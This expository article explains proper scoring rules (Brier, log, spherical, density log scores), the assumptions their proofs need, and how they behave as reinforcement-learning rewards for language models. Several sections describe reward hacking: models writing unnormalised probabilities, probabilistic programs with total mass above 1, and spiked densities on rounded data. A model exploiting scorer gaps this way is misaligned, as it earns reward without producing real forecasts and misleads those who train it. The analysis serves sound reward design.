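# Proper scoring rules as training rewards, and what happens outside their domain

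## How a score can reward an honest forecast, and what the proof assumes

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a probability forecast and its outcome into a number. Meteorologists use scoring rules to check forecasts, economists use them to draw out what people believe, and statisticians use them to fit models to data. The tournament sites Good Judgment Open and Metaculus grade their forecasters with two of the oldest, the Brier score and the log score. AI researchers have recently begun to use scoring rules as rewards to train language models.

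A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can do no better, on average, than to report the probabilities they actually hold. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Glenn Brier was the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", in 1950, and John McCarthy first stated the condition clearly in 1956. The proof that a rule is proper rests on assumptions, and a model in training can violate some that a weather forecaster would hardly think of violating.

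### A forecast of rain

Suppose a forecaster believes the probability of rain tomorrow is 0.7 and reports a probability r, which can be any number from 0 to 1. A broadcaster pays the forecaster according to the report's Brier score. For a single yes-or-no event, this score is minus the squared difference between the report and the outcome, with rain counted as 1 and no rain as 0, so the forecaster receives −(1 − r)² if it rains and −r² if it doesn't. These payments are fines, but the broadcaster could add the same fixed fee to both without changing which report is best.

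A naive alternative is to pay the forecaster the probability they assigned to the outcome that occurred, which is r if it rains and 1 − r if it stays dry. The table shows the payments for three reports and their expected values, calculated from the forecaster's own belief of 0.7.

| Report | Brier score if it rains | Brier score if it stays dry | Expected Brier score | Expected naive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
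| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.25 | 0.66 |

Under the Brier score, the honest report of 0.7 does best on average. The bold report of 0.9 scores slightly better on rainy days but much worse on dry ones, and its expected score is the same as that of the timid report of 0.5. For any report r, the expected score is −0.21 − (r − 0.7)², so the forecaster loses, on average, the square of the difference between report and belief.

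Under the naive score, a forecaster does best by exaggerating. The expected score is 0.3 + 0.4r, which rises with r to a maximum of 0.70 at r = 1. A forecaster who thought rain only slightly more likely than not would also do best by reporting it as certain.

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, the technical report behind their 2007 journal article, call the naive score the linear score. They show that it has the same fault when the forecast is a density for a continuous quantity, a curve whose area over an interval gives the probability of that interval. If a forecaster's true belief is the standard bell curve, reporting that curve scores about 0.28 on average. Reporting a flat block of density between −0.5 and 0.5 scores about 0.38, even though it rules out outcomes to which the forecaster gives more than half the probability. Gneiting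 and Raftery also mention a similar "probability score" that meteorologists proposed in 1999, which adds up the reported density near the observed value and is also improper.

### Proper, strictly proper, and the domain

The general definition needs three pieces of notation. Let 𝒫 be a class of probability distributions over the possible outcomes, convex in the sense that any mixture of two members is also a member. Write S(P, x) for the score of the report P when the outcome x occurs. Write S(P, Q) for the average of that score when the outcomes follow the distribution Q. The score S is proper relative to 𝒫 if

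S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for all P and Q in 𝒫.

It is strictly proper relative to 𝒫 if the two sides are equal only when P = Q. If the true distribution is in the class, then under a proper score no other report in the class has a higher expected score than the true distribution, and under a strictly proper score every other report has a lower one. This is Gneiting and Raftery's definition. Waghmare and Ziegel treat the score as a penalty and reverse the inequality. From here on, a higher score is better.

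A score that gives 1 point if the outcome the forecaster rated most likely occurs, and 0 otherwise, is proper but not strictly proper. A forecaster who believes an event has a probability of 0.7 will average 0.7 points by reporting 0.7, and the same by reporting 0.51 or 0.99. No report does better than the honest one, but the score gives the forecaster no reason to choose it over the others.

Plotting expected payment against the forecaster's belief q shows why the Brier score rewards honesty whatever the belief. Each report fixes the two possible payments, so its expected payment is a straight line in q. For a report of 0.9 the line runs from −0.81 at q = 0 to −0.01 at q = 1; for a report of 0.7 it runs from −0.49 to −0.09. Each line touches the U-shaped curve −q(1 − q) from below, only at the point where q equals the report. The honest report's line is therefore the highest at q, so reporting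 honestly maximizes the expected payment. Gneiting and Raftery prove that, apart from some technical exceptions, all proper scores have this form, in which the honest expected score is a convex function of the distribution and each report gives a tangent to it. Under the naive score, the lines all cross at q = 0.5, and for any other belief a report of either 0 or 1 has the highest expected payment.

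Both P and Q in the definition range only over the class 𝒫, which is the domain of the score. Waghmare and Ziegel warn that a formula may make sense on a wide class but be proper only on part of it, so anyone who calls a score proper has to name the class. Domains differ between scores. The continuous ranked probability score, for example, is strictly proper for distributions on the real line with a finite mean.

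### What the proof takes for granted

The inequality leads to honest reports only under four assumptions.

1. The report lies in the class. The proof compares the honest report with other members of 𝒫. It has no bearing on a list of probabilities that add up to 1.8, or on a density with too much area under it.

2. The true distribution lies in the class. Tomorrow's rainfall in millimetres is a case where this can fail, because there is a substantial chance of exactly zero. A distribution with such a lump has no ordinary density, so a score whose class contains only densities carries no guarantee for it.

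3. The report and the forecaster's other acts do not change the event. The definition holds Q still while P varies. A forecaster who could seed the clouds, and so make rain certain, would raise the best attainable Brier score from −0.21 to 0, and no clause in the definition counts that as cheating.

4. The forecaster maximises the expected score itself, not a transformed version of it. Multiplying the score by a positive constant is harmless, and so is adding an amount that depends only on the outcome. Other changes may not be. If the broadcaster pays a bonus only for Brier scores above −0.05, the honest report of 0.7 never earns it, while a report of 0.9 earns it whenever rain falls.

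Atmospheric scientists often break the fourth assumption by publishing skill scores, which rescale a forecaster's average score so that a reference forecast gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. Gneiting and Raftery point out that these skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. For yes-or-no events, though, a 1973 analysis of the Brier skill score showed that the gain from misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

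The distribution Q also has two readings. It can be what a human forecaster believes, in which case the theorem is about honesty, and a sincere forecaster with foolish beliefs still maximises the payment they expect. A statistician fitting a model instead takes Q to be the distribution that generated the data, which makes the theorem about accuracy. Training a model relies on this second reading, so we need to assume only that the training procedure raises the average score on real outcomes, not that the model has beliefs.

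### A forecaster in training

In reinforcement learning, a language model is a policy, meaning that for each prompt it assigns a probability to every text it might produce. Training samples some of these texts, uses a reward function to give each one a number, and updates the model's parameters to make texts with higher rewards more likely. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) states the goal as choosing the parameters that maximise the average reward over prompts and sampled outputs. If the prompt asks for a probability and the reward function is the Brier score, the model acts as the forecaster.

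One common algorithm for these updates is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes as a cornerstone of training for reasoning. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used it to train DeepSeek's reasoning models in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. For each question, they sampled 16 outputs and scored each one, then subtracted the group's mean from each score and divided the result by the group's standard deviation. The update makes outputs above the mean more probable and those below it less probable. A cap on the size of each change and a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model keep the steps small.

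The rain example shows how such a comparison works with a proper score. Suppose a group of four outputs contains the reports 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.9. If it rains, their Brier scores are −0.25, −0.09, −0.01 and −0.01, with a mean of −0.09. The update favours the two exaggerated reports and neither favours nor penalises the honest report of 0.7, because its score equals the mean. If the day stays dry, the mean is −0.59, and the honest report scores 0.10 above it while the exaggerated ones score 0.22 below. Weighted by the true chances of 0.7 for rain and 0.3 for dry weather, the honest report scores 0.03 above the group mean and each of the others 0.01 below. A single update can therefore favour exaggeration, and the advantage of the honest report emerges only over many days.

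These figures leave out the division by the standard deviation. That division gives rainy and dry groups different weights, so it transforms the score in the sense of the fourth assumption. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the division favours questions whose sampled answers differ little in correctness, and some researchers drop it.

The update uses only the scores, so a higher score has the same effect on the parameters whether the output was a better forecast or the scoring program mishandled it.

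### The score as a loss and the score as a reward

Machine learning used proper scores long before it used them as rewards for text. In the earlier use, the score with its sign reversed serves as a loss. The network ends in a fixed output layer that converts its inputs into positive numbers that sum to 1, one for each possible outcome. Training calculates how the score of that list would change with each parameter, and moves the parameters in the direction that improves the score. Waghmare and Ziegel describe the general method as searching a family of distributions for the one with the best average score. Maximum likelihood, the standard method of classical statistics, is the case where the score is the log score. Because the output layer is fixed, every setting of the parameters yields a member of the family, so the first assumption holds however much training changes the parameters.

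When the score is used as a reward, the model writes an output, and a separate program calculates a number from it and returns only that number. This is useful when the right answer is only partly revealed. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) gives the example of a system that forwards a message to one department. The result shows whether that department was the right one, but not which other department would have been. When the label is known, the paper favors using the score as a loss, because this reaches the same optimum without sampling noise.

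Reinforcement learning does not by itself remove the guarantee. *Narrow Decision Models* describes an open implementation that samples one option from a fixed list according to the model's own probabilities. If the model gave the sampled option probability p, the reward is 1 − p when the option is right and −p when it is wrong. On average, the update is half the slope of the Brier score. The list is fixed and the probabilities still come from an output layer, so the reports stay in the class the guarantee covers.

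The reward matters more here than the algorithm. Suppose the same model earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, as is usual in training on questions with checkable answers. If it answers "rain" with probability r when the chance of rain is 0.7, its expected reward is 0.7r + 0.3(1 − r). This is the naive score from the table, and it rises with r, so training pushes r towards 1. *Narrow Decision Models* therefore predicts that a model trained this way will be overconfident.

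The first assumption can fail when a model writes its forecast as free-form text, because no output layer forces the probabilities to sum to 1. The model can write "rain 0.9, dry 0.9", for example. If the scoring program uses the log score, which is the logarithm of the number beside the actual outcome, that text scores −0.11 whether or not it rains. The honest pair of 0.7 and 0.3 scores −0.61 on average. Guo and colleagues add a format reward for placing reasoning inside set markers, but a reward of this kind is only one term in the total, and a model can forgo it if another term offers more.

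For a yes-or-no event, it is easy to ensure that the probabilities add up to 1. The scoring program accepts only a single number from 0 to 1 and works out the other probability itself. Richer outputs are harder to check. In *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026) had a language model write probabilistic programs, pieces of code that are meant to define a distribution over data. A trusted scorer runs the untrusted code, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability the code assigns to the data. Common languages for such programs do not force those probabilities to add up to 1. Karwowski and colleagues prove that if the probabilities add up to 1, maximising the average score is the same as bringing the program's distribution as close as possible to the true one. Without that condition, a program can raise its score without fitting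 the data any better.

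## Scores for a finite list of outcomes, from 1950

Meteorologists had argued for more than half a century about how to grade weather forecasts when Brier (1950) proposed a new scale in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. The existing systems encouraged forecasters to hedge. Norton (2017), in *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities*, gives the example of a forecaster who must name a single temperature for tomorrow. A forecaster graded on exact hits does best to name the most probable temperature, one graded on average absolute error does best to name the median, and one graded on the root of the average squared error does best to name the mean. Forecasters with identical beliefs could therefore announce different temperatures depending on how they are graded.

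Brier asked instead for a probability for every possible kind of weather, and scored the whole list.

### Three formulas

Suppose exactly one of m outcomes will occur. Let p = (p₁, …, pₘ) be their true probabilities, q = (q₁, …, qₘ) the report, and y the outcome that occurs. The Brier score codes the actual outcome as 1 and the others as 0, and adds up the squared errors:

S(q, y) = −(1 − q_y)² − Σ qⱼ² over the other outcomes = 2q_y − Σqⱼ² − 1.

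With two outcomes, this score is twice the single-number version in the rain example, because the errors on "rain" and "dry" are the same size.

Brier argued for the formula using frequencies. Suppose a forecaster gives the same report on each of ten days, and it rains on seven of them. The report (0.7, 0.3) averages −0.42 per day, and no other fixed report scores higher. A forecaster who reports (1, 0), certain rain, every day averages −0.60. Brier predicted that forecasters who wrote down only zeros and ones would soon learn that they were "fooling nobody but" themselves.

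The log score, log q_y, dates from a 1952 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, so a report that gave 0.7 to what happened earns −0.36 nats. The spherical score, which Waghmare and Ziegel trace to a 1964 paper in psychology, divides the probability of the actual outcome by the length of the whole list:

S(q, y) = q_y / ‖q‖, where ‖q‖ = √(Σqⱼ²).

Dividing a list by its length moves it onto a sphere of radius 1, hence the name.

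The Brier, spherical and log scores are all strictly proper for lists of probabilities that sum to 1, but they respond to different features of the list. With three outcomes and a report that gave 0.5 to the one that occurred, the Brier score is −0.375 if the other half was split evenly and −0.5 if it all went to one wrong outcome. The spherical score also falls, from 0.82 to 0.71. The log score is −0.69 in both cases because it depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* reports that Shuford, Albert and Massengill proved in the 1960s that the logarithm is the only proper score determined by a differentiable function of that probability, and shows that differentiability is unnecessary. (The result is informative only for three or more outcomes, because with two, one probability fixes the other.) Many statisticians count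 the log score's dependence on a single probability as a virtue, but it also makes the score vulnerable when reports need not sum to 1.

The scores also differ in how much they penalize confident errors. Gneiting and Raftery present a theorem of Mark Schervish about yes-or-no events. The theorem concerns decisions in which someone takes a precaution if the stated probability exceeds a threshold c, which depends on the cost of the precaution and the loss it would prevent. Under mild conditions, a proper score is a weighted total of the losses from bad decisions at all thresholds. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The log score gives a threshold the weight 1/(c(1 − c)), which is 4 at c = 0.5 and about 101 at c = 0.01, so mistakes about very rare or nearly certain events count for much more.

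### One construction for all three

In 1971 the statistician Leonard Savage described how to build proper scores from convex functions, extending a result that McCarthy had stated in 1956. Choose a convex function G of the report and set

S(q, y) = G(q) + ∇G(q)·(e_y − q).

Here e_y is the list with a 1 for the actual outcome and 0 for the rest, and ∇G(q) is the gradient of G at q, the list of G's slopes in each entry of q. The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results.

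This is the tangent picture from the rain example, with a flat surface touching the graph of G at q in place of a line. The score is the height of that surface above the point e_y. The average of the lists e_y, with weights p₁ to pₘ, is p itself, so the expected score is

S(q, p) = G(q) + ∇G(q)·(p − q),

which is the height of the same surface above p. As before, the surface never rises above the graph, so the expected score is at most G(p), which the honest report earns. If G is strictly convex, every other report earns less.

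For the Brier score, take G(q) = Σqⱼ² − 1. Each slope is 2qⱼ, and

S(q, y) = Σqⱼ² − 1 + 2q_y − 2Σqⱼ² = 2q_y − Σqⱼ² − 1.

For the spherical score, take G(q) = ‖q‖. Each slope is qⱼ/‖q‖, and

S(q, y) = ‖q‖ + q_y/‖q‖ − ‖q‖ = q_y/‖q‖.

For the log score, take G(q) = Σqⱼ log qⱼ, which is Shannon's entropy with the sign reversed. Each slope is log qⱼ + 1, and

S(q, y) = Σqⱼ log qⱼ + log q_y + 1 − Σqⱼ log qⱼ − Σqⱼ = log q_y + 1 − Σqⱼ.

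When the report sums to 1, the last two terms cancel and leave Good's formula.

### Reports that do not sum to 1

Gneiting and Raftery state the theorem for lists that sum to 1, but the argument only requires this of the true probabilities p, which sum to 1 because exactly one outcome occurs. The report can be any list at which G has a gradient, provided G is convex on a region that contains both the report and p. The result for an unnormalised report therefore depends on the shape of G outside the set of probability lists.

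The next table gives expected scores when the true probabilities are (0.7, 0.3). The "plain" log score is log q_y, and the last column includes the two extra terms from Savage's construction.

| Report | Mass | Brier | Spherical | Plain log | log q_y + 1 − Σqⱼ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.3) | 1 | −0.420 | 0.762 | −0.611 | −0.611 |
| (0.35, 0.15) | 0.5 | −0.565 | 0.762 | −1.304 | −0.804 |
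| (1, 1) | 2 | −1.000 | 0.707 | 0 | −1.000 |
| (1.4, 0.6) | 2 | −1.000 | 0.762 | 0.082 | −0.918 |
| (7, 3) | 10 | −47.400 | 0.762 | 1.692 | −7.308 |

The expected Brier score is ‖p‖² − 1 − ‖q − p‖², a constant minus the squared distance between the report q and the true probabilities p. The honest report is therefore the unique best in expectation among all lists of real numbers, including lists with negative entries. This result depends on the terms for the outcomes that did not occur. If the score used only the entry for the actual outcome, as −(1 − q_y)², the report (1, 1) would get the maximum score of 0 whichever of the two outcomes occurred.

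Under the spherical score, doubling every entry of a report also doubles its length, so the score stays the same. The graph of ‖q‖ is a straight line along each ray from the origin, and the flat surface touches it along the whole ray. The honest report therefore ties with all its positive multiples, so the score is still proper on this wider class but no longer strictly proper. The tie matters little, because a reader can divide the report by its total to recover p. The report (1, 1) still has a lower expected score than the honest report because its proportions are wrong. A list of zeros has no spherical score, so a scoring program has to handle it separately.

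If a report's entries need not sum to 1, the plain log score has no best report, because multiplying every entry by c > 1 adds log c to the score whatever happens. Capping each entry at 1 restores a maximum, but the best report is then 1 for every outcome, whether the chance of rain is 0.7 or 0.01. That report always scores 0 and conveys nothing about the weather. Models trained to write probability programs have exploited the same gap by producing ones whose total probability mass exceeds 1.

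Savage's construction closes the gap with the terms 1 − Σqⱼ, which amount to a charge on mass. To see how the charge works, write the report as c times a list r that does sum to 1. The score is then

log r_y + (log c + 1 − c).

The first part is the ordinary log score of r. The bracket depends only on the mass c. It is 0 when c = 1 and negative for any other mass: −0.31 at c = 2, −0.19 at c = 0.5 and −6.70 at c = 10. Among all lists of positive numbers, the expected score therefore reaches its maximum only at q = p, which makes the charged score strictly proper on this whole class.

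With a charge of k nats per unit of mass, the best report is p divided by k. At half a nat per unit, a forecaster does best by doubling every probability. Near a mass of 1, the charge exactly offsets the forecaster's gain from inflating the report only if the rate is one nat per unit.

The usual formula, log q_y, leaves out the term 1 − Σqⱼ because it is 0 for any list that sums to 1. For such a list, the entries of e_y − q sum to 0, so adding the same constant to every slope in ∇G doesn't change the score. We can therefore use the slopes log qⱼ instead of log qⱼ + 1, and the construction gives log q_y directly. For a list outside the domain, with a different sum, the two formulas differ by 1 − Σqⱼ.

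Another repair is to divide the report by its total before taking the logarithm. This gives log(q_y/Σqⱼ), which comes from the convex function Σqⱼ log(qⱼ/Σqᵢ). Like the spherical score, it gives the honest report and all its multiples the same score. The two are related through a family of pseudospherical scores, due to Good, that Gneiting and Raftery describe. The family replaces the squares in the spherical formula with other powers α > 1 and, after suitable rescaling, approaches the log score as α approaches 1. Every member gives a report and its multiples the same score, so for reports that do not sum to 1 the limit is the normalised log score rather than the plain one. Normalising a report and penalising its total both require knowing that total, which a scorer can find by addition when the list is finite.

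### One number for a yes-or-no event

A forecaster who states only one number, q, for the probability of rain cannot make the probabilities add up to more than 1, because the scorer assigns 1 − q to dry weather. The log score is log q if it rains and log(1 − q) if it stays dry. As q approaches 1, the score for rain rises towards 0, but the score for dry weather falls without limit. To score 0 in both cases, the forecaster would have to state a separate probability of 1 for each.

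Gneiting and Raftery make the same change in their treatment of yes-or-no events, where the domain consists of single numbers between 0 and 1 instead of pairs. Savage's construction then needs only a convex function of one variable:

S(q, yes) = G(q) + (1 − q)G′(q), and S(q, no) = G(q) − qG′(q).

The scorer still has to check that the reported probability is between 0 and 1. A report of 1.2 would score 0.18 nats on a rainy day, but on a dry day the score would be the logarithm of −0.2, which is undefined. Rejecting such a report keeps the guarantee, while clipping it to a permitted value raises further questions when the score is a reward. For longer lists of outcomes, the forecaster could state all but one of the probabilities and let the scorer calculate the last. The scorer would then have to check that the stated probabilities are non-negative and total at most 1.

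Single probabilities can still conflict when the questions are related. Suppose a forecaster gives each of three candidates a probability of 0.5 of winning an election that one of them must win. Each probability is valid on its own, but together they sum to 1.5. If the scorer treats them as three yes-or-no forecasts, the forecaster scores log 0.5 for the winner and log(1 − 0.5) for each loser, a total of −2.08. Giving each candidate one third would score −1.91, whoever won. If the scorer instead applies the log score only to the winner's probability, the inflated forecast scores better than the normalised one, −0.69 against −1.10, again whoever wins.

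### Beliefs that break the axioms

In both comparisons, one forecast beats the other in every possible case, so we can rank them without knowing any true probabilities. Philosophers say the better forecast dominates the worse one. They have used dominance to argue that a person's credences, or degrees of belief, should obey the axioms of probability. A set of credences is coherent if some probability distribution would produce all of them, and incoherent otherwise.

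Bruno de Finetti began this line of work with the quadratic score. Dennis Lindley extended it to a broad class of scores in 1982, but he had to transform the forecasts, which made the result harder to interpret. In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007, published in revised form in 2009), Predd, Osherson and colleagues removed the transformation. They score each event as a separate yes-or-no forecast, using any continuous, strictly proper score, and add up the results. They prove that for any incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast scores better in every possible case, and that no other forecast scores at least as well as a coherent one in every case.

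In an example from Predd and colleagues, event E can occur only if F does, as heavy rain can occur only if it rains. A forecast of 0.95 for E and 0.55 for F is incoherent because it gives the more specific event the higher probability. They compare it with a forecast of 0.6 for E and 0.9 for F. The Brier totals below have their signs reversed, so higher is better.

| What happens | 0.6 for E, 0.9 for F | 0.95 for E, 0.55 for F |
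|---|---|---|
| E and F | −0.170 | −0.205 |
| F but not E | −0.370 | −1.105 |
| Neither | −1.170 | −1.205 |

The proof is geometric. Each row of the table corresponds to a list of truth values: (1, 1), (0, 1) or (0, 0). De Finetti showed that the coherent forecasts are exactly the mixtures of such lists, which here fill a triangle with the three lists as its corners. Savage's construction turns the score into a measure of closeness. Apart from an amount that depends only on what happens, the score of a forecast q when the truth values are v is minus the gap

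G(v) − G(q) − ∇G(q)·(v − q).

Mathematicians call this gap a Bregman divergence, and for the Brier score it is the squared distance from v to q. An incoherent forecast lies outside the triangle. By a version of Pythagoras's theorem, moving it to the nearest point of the triangle, as measured by this divergence, brings it closer to all three corners, so it scores better whichever corner represents the actual outcome. Predd and colleagues need an additional argument for scores such as the logarithm, whose slopes become infinite at probabilities of 0 and 1.

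A forecast of 0.9 for rain and 0.5 for dry weather is incoherent because the probabilities add up to 1.4 instead of 1. The nearest coherent forecast under the Brier score subtracts 0.2 from each, giving 0.7 and 0.3. This raises the score from −0.26 to −0.18 if it rains, and from −1.06 to −0.98 if it stays dry. The gain is 0.08 in both cases, which is the squared distance between the two forecasts.

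The theorem does not cover the plain log score because that score has no term for events that don't occur. Under it, a forecast of (1, 1) scores 0 whatever the weather, so it beats every coherent forecast that gives both outcomes a positive probability.

### Does the choice of score assume the answer?

In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce used dominance to argue that anyone who cares about the accuracy of their credences should make them coherent, meaning that they obey the probability axioms. Norton, a philosopher of science, objects that the choice of accuracy measure already determines this conclusion. If we replace the squares in the Brier score with another power n, the result still looks like a measure of accuracy, since it rises with the credence in the true outcome and falls with the credence in any other. But with three or more outcomes, n = 2 is the only power for which incoherent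 credences are always dominated by coherent ones.

One of Norton's examples has 28 outcomes and raises each error to the power n = 4. The natural coherent report gives 1/28 to each outcome, and its penalty is about 0.86 whichever outcome occurs. Giving 1/4 to each outcome lowers the penalty to about 0.42, even though these credences sum to 7. Powers below 2 favor credences that sum to less than 1. With 11 outcomes and n = 1.1, the best equal credences are about one ten-billionth each. Norton shows that even a power of 1.99 or 2.01 would break the result, although only slightly.

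Restricting the argument to strictly proper scores does not satisfy Norton, because statisticians designed those scores to reward probabilities. If a person has credences of 0.9 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, and uses them as weights to compute an expected Brier score, the best report is 0.6 and 0.4, which are the same credences rescaled to sum to 1. Norton describes this as a reward for lying. The example is weaker than it seems, because such a weighted total is not really an expectation. With these credences, a guaranteed payment of 1 would have an "expected" value of 1.5. Norton acknowledges this problem with expectations for incoherent believers.

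The rest of the objection is harder to answer. Defenders of the dominance argument have proposed several conditions that an accuracy measure should meet, but Norton thinks each seems natural only to people who already favour probabilities. One condition, from Richard Pettigrew's 2016 work, requires total inaccuracy to be the sum of the inaccuracies of the separate credences. Five inaccuracies of 0.1 then count the same as four of 0.01 and one of 0.46. Norton sees no reason why accuracy should require these two sets to count the same.

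The best reply starts by weakening the argument's assumptions. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, reports that the theorem holds without the summing condition. Pettigrew announced this result with a flawed proof, and Michael Nielsen and Pruss each found a correct one. Pruss then replaces continuity with a weaker condition and shows that no condition weaker than that is enough.

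Some condition of this kind is necessary, as one of Pruss's examples shows. It amounts to the spherical score plus a bonus of 1 point if the outcome the report favours occurs, with ties counted as favouring rain. This score is strictly proper, but it jumps where the favoured outcome changes. Suppose it gives some incoherent report 1.2 points whether or not it rains. Every coherent forecaster expects to score more than that by reporting honestly, since the lowest expected score, at 50–50, is 1.207. But no coherent report scores above 1.2 in both cases, because each scores at most 0.71 when the outcome it favours doesn't occur.

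Apart from this condition, the only remaining assumption is that a person with coherent credences should never expect an incoherent report to score as well as their own credences. The plain log score violates this assumption, because someone with credences of 0.7 and 0.3 expects a score of −0.611 from reporting them honestly and 0 from reporting (1, 1).

Joyce defended an assumption of this kind in 2009 by appealing to known chances. Someone who knows that a die is fair should be allowed a credence of 1/6 in each face, and under a good measure of accuracy they should not expect a better score from different credences. Norton's fourth-power measure fails this test. Under it, someone who knows that a 28-sided die is fair would expect a better score from raising their credence in each face from 1/28 to 1/4. People can reject that change without having decided what credences to hold when the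 chances are unknown. The theorem is then informative because it extends a constraint from dice to elections, diagnoses and other cases where nobody knows the chances.

Norton answers that accommodating probabilities in this way excludes every alternative to them. For example, the Dempster–Shafer theory of belief functions lets a person express complete ignorance by assigning zero belief to each outcome separately, but a strictly proper score counts that as a mistake. Norton's answer succeeds against the claim that accuracy alone proves the probability axioms. A defender of the accuracy argument has to add that credences should match known chances and that a credence of zero means the same thing in every case.

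The dispute matters less for forecasts scored against events. Norton accepts that using proper scores is benign there, because the frequencies of the possible outcomes already sum to 1. A person designing a reward may choose a score because it penalises incoherent reports, without any circularity. Norton's power scores are still a useful warning, since a formula can reward accuracy in an intuitive sense and yet give its best score to a report that is far from being a probability distribution.

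## The log score for continuous quantities, from 1952

Good's log score also works for quantities that can take any value in a range, such as tomorrow's temperature. Any one exact value of such a quantity normally has probability zero, so the forecaster reports a density q instead of a list of probabilities. The density gives the probability per unit of the scale around each value, and the total area under its curve is 1. If the value x occurs, the forecaster's score is log q(x).

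### A score with no ceiling

Unlike a probability, a density can exceed 1, so a log score can be positive. Suppose a forecaster spreads probability evenly over lengths from 0 to 0.1 metres. The density must be 10 for the area to equal 1, so the forecast scores log 10, or 2.30 nats, if the length falls in that range. In centimetres the same forecast has a density of 0.1 and scores −2.30. The change of unit subtracts 4.61 nats from every forecaster's score, so comparisons between forecasters stay the same. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, proves that these comparisons also survive any smooth one-to-one change of scale, such as converting wind speed to wind power, which depends on the cube of the speed.

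The log score for a density also has no upper limit, even for honest forecasters. A forecaster whose belief is a bell curve with standard deviation σ expects to score −1.42 − log σ by reporting it. That is −1.42 nats for σ = 1, 3.19 for σ = 0.01 and 12.40 for σ = 10⁻⁶. A very high score may therefore only mean that the quantity was easy to predict, whereas with a finite list of outcomes, any log score above 0 proves that the report was invalid.

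### The shortfall of a wrong report

Let p be the true density and q the report. The expected score of the report is ∫ p(x) log q(x) dx, and it falls short of the honest report's expected score by

∫ p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) ) dx.

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the report from the truth. To see that it is never negative, use the fact that log t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, with equality only at t = 1. Setting t = q/p shows that the most a forecaster can gain by reporting q instead of p is

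∫ p log(q/p) dx ≤ ∫ p (q/p − 1) dx ≤ ∫ q dx − ∫ p dx = 1 − 1 = 0.

The last step needs both densities to have a mass of 1, so the proof does not cover unnormalised reports. If the truth is a bell curve with standard deviation 1, reporting a standard deviation of 2 lowers the expected score by 0.32 nats and reporting 0.5 lowers it by 0.81, so here overconfidence lowers the score more than the same degree of underconfidence.

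The derivation also assumes that p and q are densities with respect to the same reference measure, which assigns a size to every set of outcomes. A density is probability per unit of that size. For temperatures, the size is usually length along the scale. For a finite list, it is the number of outcomes in the set, so the density of an outcome is its probability. Gneiting and Raftery state that the log score is strictly proper for the class of all distributions that have a density with respect to one fixed reference measure. A distribution belongs to this class only if it gives zero probability to every set of size zero.

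Rainfall fails this test when the reference measure is length, because it has a positive probability of being exactly zero, which is a single point. Gneiting and Raftery mention a mixed reference measure as a remedy, which adds a size of 1 for the point zero. The forecaster then scores the logarithm of the probability they gave to no rain on a dry day, and the logarithm of their density at the measured amount on a wet day. Switching from millimetres to centimetres adds log 10 to the score on wet days only, which does no harm because the addition depends only on the outcome.

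Metaculus also uses a mixed reference measure at the edges of its numerical questions. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, forecasters draw a density only inside a question's range. If the answer falls outside, the platform scores the total probability they gave to that side. Such a measure works only if the scorer knows in advance where the lumps of probability lie.

### Spikes on rounded data

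Recorded data often take only discrete values. Suppose that a quantity is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10, and that the scorer asks for a density with respect to length. A forecaster can report ten narrow rectangular spikes, one on each whole number, each with width ε and area 0.1. Each spike has height 0.1/ε, so the report scores log(0.1/ε) whichever number occurs.

| Width of each spike | Height | Score in nats |
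|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −2.30 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 2.30 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 4.61 |
| 0.000001 | 100,000 | 11.51 |

The score grows without limit as the spikes narrow. Every report in the table is a density with a total area of exactly 1, so checking the area would not rule any of them out. The proof covers only distributions that have densities. It does not apply here because the true distribution puts all its probability on ten points, whose combined length is zero, and so has no density.

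A spike of width ε that contains probability r scores log r − log ε. The first term is the ordinary log score for a list, which still rewards the right proportions. The second rewards narrowness and can outweigh the first. Suppose the whole numbers from 1 to 10 are equally likely. A forecaster who puts 0.91 on the number 1 and 0.01 on each of the others, using spikes a millionth wide, still averages 9.66 nats. An honest forecaster who spreads the probability evenly from 0.5 to 10.5 gets −2.30.

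A cruder trick is to use spikes with no width. Changing a density at a single point leaves every area under the curve unchanged, so a forecaster could report a smooth curve but set its value to 10¹⁰⁰ at each whole number. The report would imply the same probabilities but score 230 nats if the outcome was a whole number. Gneiting and Raftery, following the statistician José Bernardo, rule this out by defining the density at a point as the limit of a surrounding region's probability divided by its size, as the region shrinks to the point. This definition doesn't protect a scorer that simply evaluates a formula at the outcome, and it doesn't rule out spikes of positive width.

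Competitors found the problem in a contest that Quiñonero-Candela, Rasmussen and colleagues set up to test how well machine learning algorithms could predict probabilities rather than single values, described in *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty Challenge* (2006). Gneiting and Raftery report that artificially high densities on the target values became an issue at the contest's workshop in April 2005. Software for scoring forecasts now flags a related difficulty. In an example from NFIDD's *Forecast evaluation*, a forecaster submits samples instead of a formula, so the program has to estimate a smooth density before it can calculate the log score. It warns that this may be inappropriate because the samples are whole numbers.

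### A mixture that collapses onto one point

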